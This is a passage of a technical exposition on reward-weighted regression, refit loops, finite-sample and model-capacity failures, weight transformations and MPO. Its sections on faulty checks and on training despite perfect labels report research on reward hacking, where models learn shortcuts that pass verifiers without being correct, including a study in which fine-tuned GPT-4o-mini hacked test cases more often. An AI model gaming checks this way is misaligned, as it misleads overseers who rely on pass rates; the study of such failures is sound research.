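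The same analysis covers a third method, which adapts Policy Search by Dynamic Programming to tasks without a fixed end. Its guarantee is similar to the conservative method's, but it needs about as many rounds as the ordinary method. Small steps can limit the damage from estimation errors, but limiting that damage does not always require slow convergence.

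## What limited samples and limited models change

The exact results assume averages over all possible runs, a policy with a separate probability for each action in each state, and fresh runs in every round. A real learner estimates the averages from a limited number of runs, often fits a less flexible model, and may reuse old runs because new ones are hard to collect.

### A refit from ten runs

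Suppose a safe action always pays 1, and a gamble pays 10 with probability 1/20 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. The starting policy picks each half the time, so its average return is 0.75. An exact refit lowers the gamble's probability to 1/3 and raises the average return to 0.83.

Suppose the agent collects only ten runs, five with each action. With probability 77%, no gamble wins and the fit drops the gamble altogether. With probability 20%, exactly one gamble wins. That run has a weight of 10, while the five safe runs have a total weight of 5, so the gamble's share rises to two-thirds and the true average return falls to 0.67. The refit makes the policy worse because the sample overstates how often the gamble wins. The EM guarantee applies only to exact averages, so it does not rule this out.

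Fresh runs usually correct such an error, as in the earlier gamble task, but they cannot restore an action whose probability has fallen to zero. Suppose an action that succeeds 90% of the time starts with a share of 5%, and the alternative succeeds 30% of the time. An exact refit raises the better action's share to 13.6%. With ten runs, there is a 61% chance that the agent has some successes but none from the better action, and a fit to those successes removes it for good. In the remaining cases the fit tends to overshoot, which keeps the average share at 13.6%, and later rounds can correct the overshoot. The agent would need about 100 runs to reduce the chance of losing the action in the first round to 1%.

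A neural network rarely gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability has much the same effect when samples are few. *F-GRPO* (2026) examines this problem in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. Only sampled correct answers provide direct positive evidence, so training affects other correct answers only indirectly. *MInTRL* (2026) argues that finite sampling changes the objective, so that training behaves as if correct answers too rare to appear in the sample earned no reward. Its remedy is to add corrected answers that the model would seldom produce but can still learn from.

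### How accurate the fit has to be

Russo bounds the damage from an imperfect fit. Let Δ be the fitted policy's excess loss on successful runs, meaning how much its average negative log-likelihood per run exceeds that of the exact refit. The success rates of the two policies then differ by at most

√(MΔ/2),

where M is the largest ratio, over all states, of the exact refit's visits to the visits in the old policy's successful runs. For a language model that answers a single prompt, M is 1, so an excess loss of 0.02 costs at most 10 percentage points. But Δ adds up over the whole answer. An excess of 0.001 per token over 1,000 tokens gives Δ = 1 and a bound of 71 points, which guarantees very little.

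M can be large when prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose a model always answers the easy half of its prompts correctly and answers the hard half correctly 1% of the time. Then only one in 101 successful answers is to a hard prompt. An exact refit would answer every prompt correctly. A fitted model that is right on only half of its attempts at hard prompts has a success rate of 75%, yet its excess loss is just 0.007, because hard prompts are rare in the filtered data. M is about 50 here, which gives a bound of 42 points on the drop in success rate, and the actual drop is 25. Russo's paper prints the ratio in M inverted. That would give a bound of 8 points, which is less than the actual drop, so the result needs the form used here.

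The bound also shows that small errors can cancel a small gain. In Russo's bandit, where the exact refit gains only 0.00005, the bound guarantees progress only if Δ is below 5 × 10⁻⁹.

### Coverage and the cost of finding successes

Russo's bound takes the excess loss as given and does not specify how many samples the learner needs. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives a sample requirement for one round of filtered training. A reference model generates chains of reasoning for each prompt, and a checker tests the final answers. On every prompt, the reference model produces the right reasoning with probability at least 1/C, where C is the coverage coefficient. If that probability is exactly 1 in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 attempts all miss the right reasoning and a 1% chance that 4,600 attempts all miss it.

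The algorithm draws C attempts per prompt, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. It discards duplicates, wrong answers and any reasoning that has a probability below 1/C under the reference model. It then selects the model that reproduces a surviving chain of reasoning on the largest number of prompts. Apart from a term for the chance of failure, the number of prompts needed for an accuracy of 1 − ε is of the order of

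d log(TKC) log(1/ε) / ε,

where d measures the complexity of the model class, T is the length of the output and K is the number of possible tokens. C appears only inside a logarithm, so poor coverage hardly increases the number of prompts. It does increase the computation, because the number of attempts per prompt grows at least in proportion to C.

Rajaraman and colleagues reduce the number of generated answers needed by training successive models on the prompts that earlier ones get wrong. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number falls from dC/ε to dC + d/ε. With C = 1,000 and a target error of 1%, it falls from 100,000d to 1,100d. The proofs assume that each candidate model gives one fixed output per prompt, that one candidate is always right, that each prompt has a single correct answer, and that training finds the best fit. Language models trained in practice do not meet all these conditions.

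### Policies that cannot represent the exact refit

If the averages are exact, the EM bound still guarantees that the expected weight never falls from one round to the next when the policy class is limited, but the limit changes where the loop can end. Suppose the two independent on-off units from before now earn a reward of 1 if both are on, 0.5 if both are off and 0 if only one is on. A policy with a separate probability for each combination would double the odds of "both on" against "both off" in every round and end with a reward of 1.

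Refitting a policy made of independent units can end at a suboptimal policy. If each unit starts out on 30% of the time, the first three refits lower this to 27%, 21% and 13%, and the units end up always off. The expected reward still rises in every round, from 0.335 toward 0.5. Units that start above one-third end up always on and earn 1. Giving every combination a positive starting probability is therefore enough to reach the optimum with a tabular policy, but not with independent units. Furmston and Lever prove that EM is attracted to any local maximum at which the expected return curves downward in every direction, even if a better maximum exists.

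A maximum-likelihood fit also spreads probability over every successful behavior. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and a steering command succeeds if its size is between 0.75 and 1.25 in either direction. The policy draws commands from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and succeeds 18% of the time. The successful left and right commands average to 0, so the refit keeps the mean there and lowers the standard deviation to about 1. The success rate rises to 24% and stays there, even though the most likely command steers straight at the obstacle. A narrow distribution around 1 would nearly always succeed, but it would give almost no probability to the successful commands on the other side, which the fit penalizes heavily. A mixture of two normal distributions could represent both sides.

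When states share parameters, the fit has to compromise between them, and it gives more weight to high-value states. Easy states can therefore slow learning in hard ones. Suppose two equally common states must use the same action probabilities. In the first, both actions always succeed. In the second, action A succeeds 20% of the time and action B never does. Starting from an even split, a separate policy for the second state would choose only A after one refit. The shared policy would choose A only 55% of the time after one refit and would need 26 refits to reach 99%, because B still succeeds in the first state.

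### Policies that cannot observe the full state

A policy that depends only on what the agent currently observes must use the same action probabilities in states that look the same. Furmston and Lever use a maze called McCallum's grid, in which the policy depends only on which sides of the current square have walls. Three squares look identical, but the best move is up in two of them and down in the third. Making the downward move more likely in the third square also makes it more likely in the other two, where moving up is better.

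In a two-step task where both steps look the same to the agent, a run succeeds only if the agent goes up first and then down. If the agent goes up with probability p at each step, it succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. Every successful run contains one move up and one move down, so a single refit sets p to 0.5 and reaches this limit. If the policy could also use the agent's previous action, a single refit would make every run succeed.

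Wierstra and colleagues extended reward-weighted regression to partially observed tasks in 2008. Russo notes that the state can include the full history of observations, so the exact theory can cover these tasks too. But with four possible observations per step, there are over a million sequences of ten observations, so the agent will rarely encounter the same one twice. The policy then has to generalize between histories, which reintroduces the errors of a limited model.

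### Reusing runs from older policies

Hachiya, Peters and Sugiyama (2011), in *Reward Weighted Regression with Sample Reuse for Direct Policy Search*, address the shortage of runs by keeping those from earlier rounds. An old run needs an importance weight, which corrects for how likely the current policy would be to produce it:

w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ; θ_current) / π(aₜ|sₜ; θ_old).

As before, the transition probabilities cancel. Multiplying each return by w makes the estimates consistent, meaning they converge to the correct values as the number of runs grows.

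The weights have high variance. If the current policy makes each of 20 actions 1.2 times as likely as the old policy did, the run's weight is 38. If it makes each action 0.8 times as likely, the weight is 0.01. A few runs can then determine the whole fit, as the single winning gamble did. Leaving out ratios for actions that come too late to affect the term in question partly reduces this variance. Hachiya and colleagues also raise the weights to a power ν between 0 and 1. Setting ν = 1 gives the full correction, which is unstable, while ν = 0 gives a stable fit that treats old runs as if they came from the current policy. At ν = 0.15, the two weights in the example differ by a factor of about 3 instead of 3,300.

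R³ chooses ν anew in each round by cross-validation. It fits policies to four-fifths of the stored runs and uses importance weights to estimate their returns on the remaining fifth. In a simulated task of balancing a ball on a seesaw, with only five new runs per round, R³ outperformed ordinary reward-weighted regression and every fixed ν tested. After 20 rounds, the policies learned with ν = 1 varied between trials about 500,000 times as much as those learned with ν = 0. On a simulated robot arm, performance with ν = 0 stopped improving after the third round, and performance with ν = 1 dropped suddenly at the fifth. R³ kept improving, but a partial correction leaves some bias, so the EM guarantee does not cover R³.

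### Refitting a fixed dataset

A set of filtered runs defines one target, the success-conditioned version of the policy that produced them. Training longer on the same runs can at best reach that target, so it is not equivalent to more rounds of the loop. The first gradient step on these runs follows the policy gradient, but Russo points out that later steps do not unless the agent collects new runs from the updated policy.

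Importance weights allow further rounds on old data, but chance results in that data continue to affect the policy. In the ten runs with one winning gamble, the gamble's average payoff was 2, against 1 for the safe action. Each importance-weighted round therefore doubles the odds of gambling. The policy ends up always gambling because that is the best action in the sample, even though its true average payoff is 0.5, less than the safe action's 1.

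Fresh samples also make better use of a fixed budget. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) compares drawing all samples from the starting model with drawing them in rounds from the latest one. The later rounds find useful outputs more often, if those outputs had a positive probability at the start. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) reports an experiment with language models in which three rounds of filtered training scored 3.2 percentage points higher on the test set than one round, with an uncertainty interval from 0.2 to 6.2. On problems unlike the training set, the gain was only 0.3 points. The three-round version also trained on more samples and for more steps, so fresh sampling may not explain the whole difference.

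### Guarantees for neural networks

With exact averages, the EM guarantee and Russo's error bound both hold for neural networks, but each covers only a single round. Neither shows that training will find a good fit or where repeated rounds will end.

The proofs of convergence to an optimal policy, including the one by Brun and Sun, require exact values and a separate probability for each action in each state. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* leaves the case of approximate models open and expects convergence to a local optimum at best. Furmston and Lever's local result covers parametric policies, but many networks violate its curvature condition. In common designs, scaling one layer's parameters up and the next layer's down leaves the policy unchanged, so the expected return is flat in that direction.

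*Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization* (2026) proves that, under regularity conditions, the best value a network can attain on the training sample converges in probability to the true optimal value as the network and the sample grow. This result concerns the optimum of an objective and does not address refit loops or whether training finds that optimum. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* analyzes repeated rounds, but it treats imperfect fits as drift from the exact step, so its conclusions depend on the size of that drift.

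Without a theorem for the whole loop, a learner can test each new policy before adopting it. Furmston and Lever did this when training a simulated cart to swing up a pole, and went back to the previous parameters whenever the estimated return fell. Such a test also needs runs, about 4,800 of each policy to detect a rise in the success rate from 60% to 62% at two standard errors.

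## What the loop maximizes under different weights and faulty checks

Refitting raises the expected weight, whether or not the weight is the return. Any non-negative weight w(τ) can replace the return in the EM bound and the convergence proofs, so under the proofs' conditions the loop approaches the highest expected w(τ) that any policy can reach. In tasks with several steps, the state must also include whatever the weight depends on, such as the reward collected so far. Whether the final policy also has the highest expected return depends on how the weight relates to the return and, if a program or another model assigns the weight, on how often that check is wrong.

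### Weights that preserve the expected return

A linear weight w = a + bG, with b positive, has the average a + bJ(π). This average ranks all policies exactly as the expected return J(π) does, and the constant a affects only the speed of the loop.

No nonlinear increasing function u(G) preserves the ranking by expected return in every task. For any such u, there are three returns x < y < z for which u(y) lies off the straight line between u(x) and u(z). A gamble between x and z that averages y has the same expected return as a sure y, but a different expected weight. If u(y) lies below the line, the loop favors the gamble, even if the gamble yields z slightly less often and therefore has the lower expected return. If u(y) lies above the line, the loop can favor a sure return slightly below y over the gamble.

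This problem does not arise in some tasks. If every run returns one of two values, such as 0 and 1, any increasing function is linear on those two points. If the policy's choices are the only source of randomness, and the policy can choose separately in every state, the best run remains the best under any increasing function.

### The 3^reward counterexample

An appendix to *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* has an example with a single choice between two actions. One always gives a reward of 1. The other gives 2 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 2/3. If the weight is 3 to the power of the reward, the sure action has a weight of 3. The risky action has a weight of 9 in a third of its runs and 1 in the rest, which averages 11/3, so it now ranks above the sure action despite its lower average reward.

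Each exact refit multiplies the odds of the risky action by 11/9. Ten refits raise its probability from 50% to 88% and lower the expected reward from 0.83 to 0.71. If the weight is the reward itself, ten refits from the same start raise the probability of the sure action to 98% and the expected reward to 0.99.

This is risk-seeking, not optimism: the gamble wins as often as it really does, but each win counts for too much, so fresh runs and larger samples do not help. The weight 3^reward values the gamble as highly as a certain reward of 1.18. For a general exponential weight exp(G/η), where η is the temperature, the equivalent certain return is

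η log E[exp(G/η)] ≈ E[G] + Var(G)/(2η).

The loop therefore favors actions with more variable rewards, especially at low temperatures. In the example, the ranking of the actions reverses when the base of the exponential exceeds 2 (a temperature below 1.44). A flatter exponential ranks the actions correctly but separates them slowly. With a base of 1.1, the loop needs 147 refits to reach the share that linear weights reach in ten. Exponentiating each action's expected reward, instead of the sampled reward, also preserves the correct ranking.

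A weight that rises ever more slowly as the return grows has the opposite effect. In the earlier case of a gamble that returns 6 one time in ten and a safe action that returns 1 half the time, the gamble has the higher expected return, 0.6 against 0.5. If the weight is the square root of the return, the average weights are 0.24 for the gamble and 0.5 for the safe action, so the loop ends with the safe action.

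The counterexample contradicts an assumption Peters and Schaal made about transforming rewards. Their rewards have no lower limit, so adding a constant cannot make them all positive. They proposed instead a strictly monotonic, non-negative transformation with a constant integral, and assumed that these conditions would leave the optimal policy unchanged. They chose τ exp(−τc), where c is in effect a cost. If the cost in the counterexample is 2 minus the reward and τ is log 3, this function also weights the sure and risky actions 9 to 11.

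In their robot problem, the reward is a fixed function of the state and the command, so an increasing transformation of the reward cannot change which command is best in any one state. It can still change the best policy if several states share parameters. Suppose a policy must use the same action probabilities in three equally common states. Action A gives a reward of 1 in all three, while action B gives 2 in one state and 0 in the other two. As in the counterexample, A has the higher average reward (1 versus 2/3), but B has the higher average weight under 3^reward (11/3 versus 3). This happens even though the state and action fully determine the reward.

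Peters and Schaal refit τ in each round, which sharpens the weights as the costs fall. In a one-dimensional example, this made learning about four times as fast. But the guarantee of improvement then covers the policy and the transformation together, so some of the improvement can come from changing the transformation rather than the policy.

### Return thresholds and top percentages

Filtering requires a yes-or-no result, but many tasks have graded returns. Russo keeps the same objective for these tasks by labeling each run a success at random, with a probability equal to its return on a scale from 0 to 1. Weighting each run by its return instead gives the same update on average, and with a limited number of runs the update varies less because there is no noise from random labels.

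A more common method is to count a run as a success if its return exceeds a threshold. The loop then maximizes the chance of passing the threshold. Russo compares the resulting one-step gain in the true return with the gain from the faithful labels:

gain with threshold / gain with faithful labels = √(Ĩ/I) × correlation.

Here, I is the action-influence for the true return, and Ĩ is the action-influence for passing the threshold. The correlation is between the actions' advantages under the two criteria. A threshold speeds up improvement if it separates the actions more sharply and still ranks them roughly the same way. If the correlation is negative, the refit lowers the expected return.

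Russo illustrates this with 100 arms that a policy initially pulls equally often. One arm has returns concentrated around its mean of 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, but their returns are mostly close to 0 or 1. Russo gives these 99 arms slightly different distributions, but the table uses a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5 for all of them.

| Weight | Average weight, special arm | Average weight, other arms | Special arm's share after one refit |
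|---|---|---|---|
| The return | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8% |
| 1 if the return exceeds 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 3.0% |
| 1 if the return exceeds 0.99 | 0.015 | 0.064 | 0.2% |

With a threshold of 0.8, the first refit raises the expected return 2.6 times as much as it does when weighting by the return itself, and the special arm gets more than half of the pulls after five refits instead of eight. Above a threshold of about 0.97, the volatile arms pass more often than the special arm. At 0.99, they pass about four times as often, so the special arm's share shrinks toward zero and the expected return falls to 0.5. Choosing a safe threshold requires some knowledge of how the returns of good and bad actions vary, which a user may not have before training.

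Another option is to keep a fixed percentage of the best runs, so the threshold rises as the policy improves. The cross-entropy method, a search procedure that repeatedly fits a distribution to the highest-scoring samples, works this way. Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*, showed that when scores are noisy, this procedure optimizes a quantile of the score instead of its expected value. Their alternative, Proportional CE, optimizes the expected value.

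In the counterexample with the sure and risky actions, a policy that starts from an even split gets a return of 2 in a sixth of its runs, all from the risky action. Keeping the top 10% therefore leaves only risky runs, and after one refit the policy always takes the risky action. Keeping the top half leaves one risky run for every two sure ones, so the risky share falls to a third, and each later round multiplies it by 2/3. The outcome switches at a kept fraction of one-third. This agrees with the quantiles, since the risky action has the higher 90th percentile and the sure action has the higher median.

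### Checks that pass wrong answers

A check can also pass outputs that fail the intended task. Gaining reward through such errors is called reward hacking. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct and the check passes 90% of those. Another 1% use a wrong shortcut that always passes, and the rest never pass. After k exact refits, the share of each kind of answer is proportional to its starting share times the kth power of its pass probability.

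| Number of refits | Correct answers | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 19% |
| 1 | 95% | 91% |
| 10 | 87% | 91% |
| 20 | 71% | 93% |
| 29 | 49% | 95% |
| 50 | 9% | 99% |

The first refit removes the answers that never pass, which accounts for all of the improvement in correctness. Each later refit multiplies the odds of the shortcut against a correct answer by 1/0.9, and the shortcut becomes more likely than a correct answer after 29 refits. The pass rate never falls, so it doesn't show that correctness peaked after the first refit.

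The shortcut gains share here only because the check sometimes rejects correct answers. If correct answers also always passed, exact refits would keep the ratio at 20 to 1 and the correct share at 95%. If no wrong answer passed, randomly rejecting most of the correct ones would not change an exact refit, because the pass probability cancels when the shares are normalized. The loop would only need more attempts to collect the same number of passing answers.

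In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error in filtered self-training on programming problems. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on 1,300 of its own programs and varied only how many of these passed all the hidden tests. The success rate on 470 new problems rose by 7.39 percentage points when all the programs passed, 3.59 when half did, and 1.89 when a quarter did, so the gain was nearly proportional to the share of correct programs. These figures are averages over 23 training runs.

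In a separate comparison, admitting a quarter of false positives lowered the result by 1.58 points. Hiding three-quarters of the correct programs for each problem changed it by only 0.03 points, as long as enough programs remained to fill the training set. This matches the calculation for random rejections. But the comparison does not cover dozens of rounds, over which even a 10% rejection rate can favor a shortcut. The result also depends on the training method. GRPO learns from rejected answers too, so wrongly rejecting correct programs pushed the model away from them.

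Zhou and colleagues found a larger effect when they replaced a strict check with a lenient one. Their model wrote complete projects for a game engine, and the strict check required each project to launch without errors. One round with this check raised the rate of clean launches on new types of games from 8.8% to 13.6%. The lenient check required only that the engine could open the project. It accepted 887 of 888 candidates, and 54 of the 67 projects selected for training failed the strict check. After training on this selection, the rate was 8.6%, no better than before training.

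More attempts per problem can make the passing answers less reliable. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the probability that a passing answer is wrong as

(1 − α)ε / ρ,

where α is the chance of a correct answer, ε the chance that a wrong answer passes, and ρ the overall pass rate. Suppose the check passes all correct answers and 1% of wrong ones. On a problem that the model solves half the time, 1% of passing answers are wrong. On a problem that it solves 1% of the time, half of them are. When human experts regraded passing answers to mathematics problems, the share of false positives rose with the number of attempts needed to find a passing answer. Models acting as judges underestimated these errors. This may explain why, in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, four times as many attempts per problem gained 1.62 points with a strict check but nothing measurable with a lenient one.

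### When correctness falls while reward rises

Neural networks can move toward wrong answers even if the check never rejects a correct one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze this for gradient training with a fixed check. Let p be the share of answers that pass and q the share of passing answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then p(1 − q), and it falls whenever

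p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p).

If each answer has its own probability and either always passes or never does, one exact refit raises p to 1 and leaves q unchanged for each prompt. Moya and colleagues identify two effects that can change q in gradient training. First, wrong answers that pass contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of all passing answers, which can reinforce their growth. Second, a parameter change that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones may make wrong answers that pass even more likely.

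In one experiment, a language model with half a billion parameters had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right final digits but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint passed the check. The starting model was fine-tuned on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of answers to test prompts passed but only 2.2% were correct. An exact refit from the starting model's proportions would have made about half the answers correct and kept that share stable. The collapse therefore came from gradient training with shared parameters. Refitting a neural network also involves shared parameters, so it could drift in the same way, but the experiment did not test this.

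Moya and colleagues also prove that no analysis of the training record alone can reveal such errors. The record contains prompts, answers, pass results and anything computed from them, and true correctness affects none of these. A task in which all passing answers are correct can therefore produce the same record as one in which many are wrong. The same argument applies to refitting, which uses only the runs and their weights.

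Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how far a checker's estimate of the error rate can be from the true rate. In their system, an inexpensive model answers mathematics questions, a second model checks the answers without seeing the solutions, and a stronger model replaces the rejected ones. They fine-tuned the first model on the replacements over several rounds. By the checker's estimate, about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong in every round, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%.

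In the experiment's single training run, the checker's error estimate stayed almost flat while the model's quality changed substantially. The result does not show that selection favored errors the checker missed, because the model trained on a stronger model's corrections instead of its own passing answers, and the training made it worse. In tests without training, the same checker passed 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. A check that works well in early rounds may therefore become less reliable as the policy improves, but the calculation with the shortcut assumes fixed pass probabilities.

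Detecting such errors requires separate information about correctness. In the shortcut example, auditing 100 passing answers would reveal about 6 wrong ones after the first refit, 14 after the tenth and 54 after the 29th. Audits can also correct the weights. If auditors examine a random quarter of the passing answers and discard the wrong ones, the shortcut's chance of entering the fit falls from 1 to 0.75. Correct answers still enter with a chance of 0.9, so each refit now multiplies their odds against the shortcut by 1.2. Any audit rate above 10% reverses the trend if the auditors make no mistakes.

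Moya and colleagues used audits in their digit task to adjust the gradient. 97.2% of test answers were correct when they audited every passing answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of the passing answers. Auditing takes little effort in this task because a program has the correct digits, but it takes more when people have to judge long answers.

### Misbehavior despite correct labels

Perfect filtering may not prevent reward hacking if the training prompts differ from the prompts that produced the runs. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with visible test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by making an exception for the wrong one, which counted as a hack. When the system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this required such exceptions, 28% of its answers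 were hacks.

The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining hacks. They then fine-tuned the model on these answers without the system prompt that had encouraged hacking. The fine-tuned model hacked more often than the original on new problems of the same type. Hacking fell when they kept the system prompt during training.

The hidden influence appears to be in the reasoning that preceded the answers. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of them was wrong. Training on the same answers also increased hacking in GPT-4o. It reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, but by less than training with the original system prompt did.

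This result is consistent with the theory of refitting, because the theory's guarantee does not apply here. The prompt is part of the state, so removing it assigns the runs to a state that did not produce them. An exact fit to the honest answers would produce no hacks on the problems in the dataset, so the increase in hacks must come from how the network generalizes from a small sample.

One reader suspected that some hacks had escaped the filter, which used a language model as the judge. Azarbal replied that the dataset had only 146 examples, that manual inspection had caught and removed two or three missed hacks, and that the effect had first appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Another reader suggested that filtering had removed the problems where the model hacks readily, leaving those where it discusses hacking without doing it. Azarbal answered that sampling ten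 times usually produced an honest answer even on problems with high hacking rates. Several readers asked for a test that trains on the code without the reasoning. Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable, and without it the role of the reasoning remains uncertain.

The researchers do not think this mechanism explains reward hacking in leading models, and they confirmed it only in this coding task. To reduce misbehavior, Azarbal later reversed the change of prompts, so that the model generates answers under prompts that discourage misbehavior and trains on them under prompts that are more tolerant of it.

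## Exponential weights on estimated values: maximum a posteriori policy optimization and its relatives

Exponential weights on sampled returns favor actions with variable outcomes, as the 3^reward counterexample shows. But they work with negative returns, and adding a constant to every return leaves the fit unchanged, whereas it slows a loop with linear weights. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduces MPO, an algorithm that keeps these advantages without favoring variable outcomes. MPO exponentiates an estimate of the action value Q instead of a sampled return. Q already averages over chance events, so a single lucky run no longer receives an exponentially large weight.

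### An auxiliary distribution with the true dynamics

MPO starts from a likelihood that rises exponentially with the return:

p(Y = 1|τ) ∝ exp(G(τ)/η),

where Y = 1 again means success and η is the temperature. For any auxiliary distribution q over trajectories, Jensen's inequality gives, up to a constant,

log p(Y = 1|π) ≥ E_q[G(τ)]/η − KL(q(τ)‖p(τ|π)).

The q that closes the gap is the policy's own distribution of trajectories, reweighted by exp(G/η). This q changes the transitions as well as the actions, because it makes favorable chance events more probable. Levine derives the effect on the action values. With rewards measured in units of the temperature, they become

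Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + log E[exp(V(s′))],

where the average is over next states and a rare but very good one can dominate it. If q has to keep the true transition probabilities, the logarithm and the exponential disappear:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + E[V(s′)].

MPO imposes this restriction. Its auxiliary distribution is

q(τ) = p(s₀) ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) q(aₜ|sₜ),

so the agent can choose q(a|s) but not the environment's response. The transition terms are the same in q(τ) and p(τ|π), and they cancel in the KL divergence. With discounting, and after multiplication by η, the bound becomes

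F(q,π) = E_q[ Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ − η KL(q(·|sₜ)‖π(·|sₜ)) ) ].

F is the expected return of q in the real environment, minus a penalty for departing from the policy π. If q equals π, the penalty is zero and F is just the expected return. F is at most the highest expected return any policy can achieve, and it reaches that value when q and π are both the optimal policy. Maximizing F therefore maximizes expected return, which is not true of maximizing the exponential likelihood itself.

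The earlier five-state task shows the difference. Its risky action returns 10 or −10 with equal probability, and its safe action returns 6 or 4. With a temperature of 5 and an even split between the actions, the unrestricted q raises the risky action's chance of returning 10 from 50% to 98% and gives that action a probability of 58%. The restricted q leaves the chance of returning 10 at 50% and gives the risky action a probability of 27%.

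Discarding the altered transitions in the M-step would not fix the unrestricted version, because the 58% share already contains the distortion. With exponential weights, an action's average weight is E[exp(G/η)], which luck can raise, whereas with linear weights the average is the action's Q, so luck does not affect the ranking.

The restriction on q leaves a gap between the bound and the log-likelihood. In this task the log-likelihood is 1.18, but the best restricted q gives a bound of only 0.62. Unlike a round of exact EM, a round of MPO therefore might not raise the likelihood. That does no harm here, because the policy with the highest exponential likelihood always takes the risky action.

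MPO's penalty measures departures from the latest policy, so it fades as the policy settles, unlike the permanent bonus for randomness that many related methods use. *VIREL* (Fellows, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) shows how a permanent bonus can change the preferred action. In its example, one action earns a reward of 1. The second earns nothing but leads to a choice among k actions that also earn nothing, where choosing randomly earns a bonus. Without discounting, and with a bonus weight of 1, the second action becomes the more likely one when k is at least 3.

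### The steps of one round

The agent first adds new runs to a replay buffer, which also holds runs from older policies. A neural network then learns the current policy's action values, Q, from the buffer. Abdolmaleki and colleagues do this with Retrace, a method that corrects each estimate of Q by the errors later in the recorded run. Each error is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the current estimate.

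Retrace multiplies importance ratios along the run to account for the change of policy, but caps each ratio at 1. In the earlier example, where each of 20 actions is 1.2 times as likely under the current policy, the cap reduces the weight from 38 to 1. The cap does not change the correct answer, because when Q is exact, each error averages zero regardless of its weight. Abdolmaleki and colleagues found the method stable in practice but note that stability may not be guaranteed with neural networks.

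For the E-step, the algorithm draws states from the buffer, samples several new actions in each state from the current policy, and scores them with the Q network, so the agent does not have to carry them out. Murphy considers the main advantage of this approach to be that it can learn from old data without high-variance importance weights. In MPO, the policy fit needs no such weights, although Retrace still uses the capped ratios.

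The size of the penalty is hard to choose by hand, because it depends on the scale of the rewards. MPO therefore maximizes the average Q under q subject to a limit ε on the average KL(q‖π). Attaching a multiplier η to this limit and setting the slope with respect to q to zero gives

q(a|s) = π(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/η) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/η).

Substituting this solution back leaves a function of η alone, the dual function:

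g(η) = ηε + η E[log Z(s)], averaging over states.

The algorithm minimizes g by gradient descent, which is straightforward because g is convex. The slope of g is ε minus the average KL divergence of q from π, so at the minimum the average divergence equals the limit ε. All states share one temperature, so q differs more from π in states where the actions differ more in value.

The M-step fits a neural network policy to the weighted actions by maximum likelihood, subject to a second limit, on KL(π_old‖π_new). This limit approximates a prior that favors parameters close to the current ones, and the method takes its name from maximum a posteriori estimation, which maximizes a likelihood together with a prior. The limit also keeps the network from overfitting the few sampled actions. For Gaussian policies, Abdolmaleki and colleagues set separate limits of 0.1 for the mean and 0.0001 for the covariance,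 so that the policy can move quickly without losing its randomness.

### One state with three actions

Suppose a policy chooses actions A, B and C with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20%, and their action values are 1, 2 and 3. The average value is 1.7. The table shows the E-step for three KL limits.

| KL limit ε | Temperature η | A | B | C | Average Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.65 | 44% | 31% | 25% | 1.81 |
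| 0.1 | 1.83 | 31% | 32% | 37% | 2.06 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 3% | 14% | 83% | 2.80 |

With a limit of 0.1, for example, the weights are exp(1/1.83) = 1.73, exp(2/1.83) = 2.98 and exp(3/1.83) = 5.15. Multiplying them by the old probabilities and rescaling gives the middle row. If all values were ten times as large, the dual would give a temperature ten times as high and the same probabilities. Adding a constant to all values would change neither, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels in the rescaling.

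For a policy stored as a table, the M-step under the second limit also has a simple solution, which is a mixture of the old policy and q. If that limit is 0.01 and q comes from the middle row, the mixture puts 31% of its weight on q, and the new policy chooses the actions 44%, 31% and 25% of the time.

The fixed KL limit makes MPO behave differently from an exact refit when the actions are almost equally good. In Russo's bandit, the refit raises the better arm's share only from 50% to 50.5%. With a limit of 0.1, the dual sets the temperature to about 0.011 and the share rises to 72%. The policy therefore improves much faster if the values are exact. But if the agent estimates them from 500 pulls of each arm, the worse arm looks better about 38% of the time, and the E-step then raises that arm's share to 72%. This happens because the dual scales the temperature to the spread in the estimated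 values, even when that spread is noise.

### Why the E-step is partial

MPO computes Q for the current policy and holds Q fixed while improving q. The resulting q is the best choice for one action if the agent follows the old policy afterwards. A full E-step would instead find the q that maximizes F over whole trajectories.

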